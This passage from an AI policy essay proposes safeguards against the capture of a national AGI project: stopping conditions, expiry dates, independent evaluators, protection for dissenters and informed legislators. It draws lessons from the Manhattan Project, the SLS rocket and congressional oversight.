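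Anthropic's delay shows that a private company can postpone its own work without being ordered to, which is mildly encouraging. But it postponed only one step, for a few weeks, and said when it expected to resume. Nobody has yet tested whether a leading lab would give up a model it had already paid for.

### Safeguards against capture

Each of the usual proposals answers a failure in one of the earlier programs.

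| Safeguard | Historical failure | Difficulty with AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Stated stopping conditions | Officials hardly reconsidered the bomb when Germany dropped out of the race | No agreed test for AGI or for adequate control |
| Expiry dates | The SLS rocket outlived its first destination | Investors supply most of the money |
| Independent evaluators | Groves was the guide when congressmen inspected Oak Ridge | Most experts work for the labs |
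| Protected dissent | Rotblat could not say why he left, and Groves held up Szilard's petition | AI may leave fewer employees to object |
| Informed legislators | Seven of 531 members of Congress had official briefings by mid-1944 | Members need technical help to judge what they hear |

Stopping conditions should cover both the reason for the project and its dangers. A project that exists to beat a rival should face a review if the rival gives up or agrees to verified limits, and it should stop if evaluators find that its developers can't control their models. Barnett and Scher say researchers still need to work out how a national project could recognize that its own strategy was too dangerous. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but a company with so much at stake shouldn't be the only judge of that.

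Expiry dates change what happens when politicians disagree. Suppose the House, the Senate and the president each have an independent 50% chance of wanting a project to continue. If its legal powers last until they are repealed, all three have to agree to end it, which has a one in eight chance of happening. If the powers expire, all three have to agree to renew them, so the chance that the project ends is seven in eight. Real politicians influence each other, and Congress can override a veto, but a project is still easier to end when its powers expire by default.

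Annual budgets are already a kind of expiry date, and they didn't stop the SLS. For a privately funded AGI project, an expiry date would be more useful on its special powers, such as priority for chips, the right to keep results secret and any permission for labs to merge. The Harrises' proposal for money that never expires would weaken the one automatic check Congress now has.

Anthropic has begun working with outside evaluators who have roughly the same access as employees, and Amodei wants the law to require this of every frontier company. Lifland supports the idea. Evaluators would need protection from the people they evaluate, since the Pentagon abolished Ernest Fitzgerald's job after he testified about the C-5A. In a state project, they should report to Congress as well as to the department in charge, or they would have the same problem as Szilard.

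They would also need someone who could act on a bad report. Amodei and Lifland both think the government should be able to block dangerous training as well as releases. Amodei wants a defined procedure to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Lifland doubts that anyone can avoid disputed judgments while the science of measuring these risks is so poor. A published procedure would at least let outsiders see who made the judgment and why.

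Protection for dissenters should cover talking to members of Congress with the right clearance. This protection matters most in the next few years, while labs still need large numbers of people. Amodei also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they followed every rule, and Mowshowitz agrees. Liability helps with the problem of many hands, because a court can hold the company responsible without deciding which engineer was most to blame. It does little about a disaster too large for any company to pay for.

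Legislators need their own experts so they don't have to rely on the people asking for money. They would also have to act early, as the British councils did against regional power companies. Congress would find it easier to attach conditions to an AGI project before the labs had merged and the contractors had started work.
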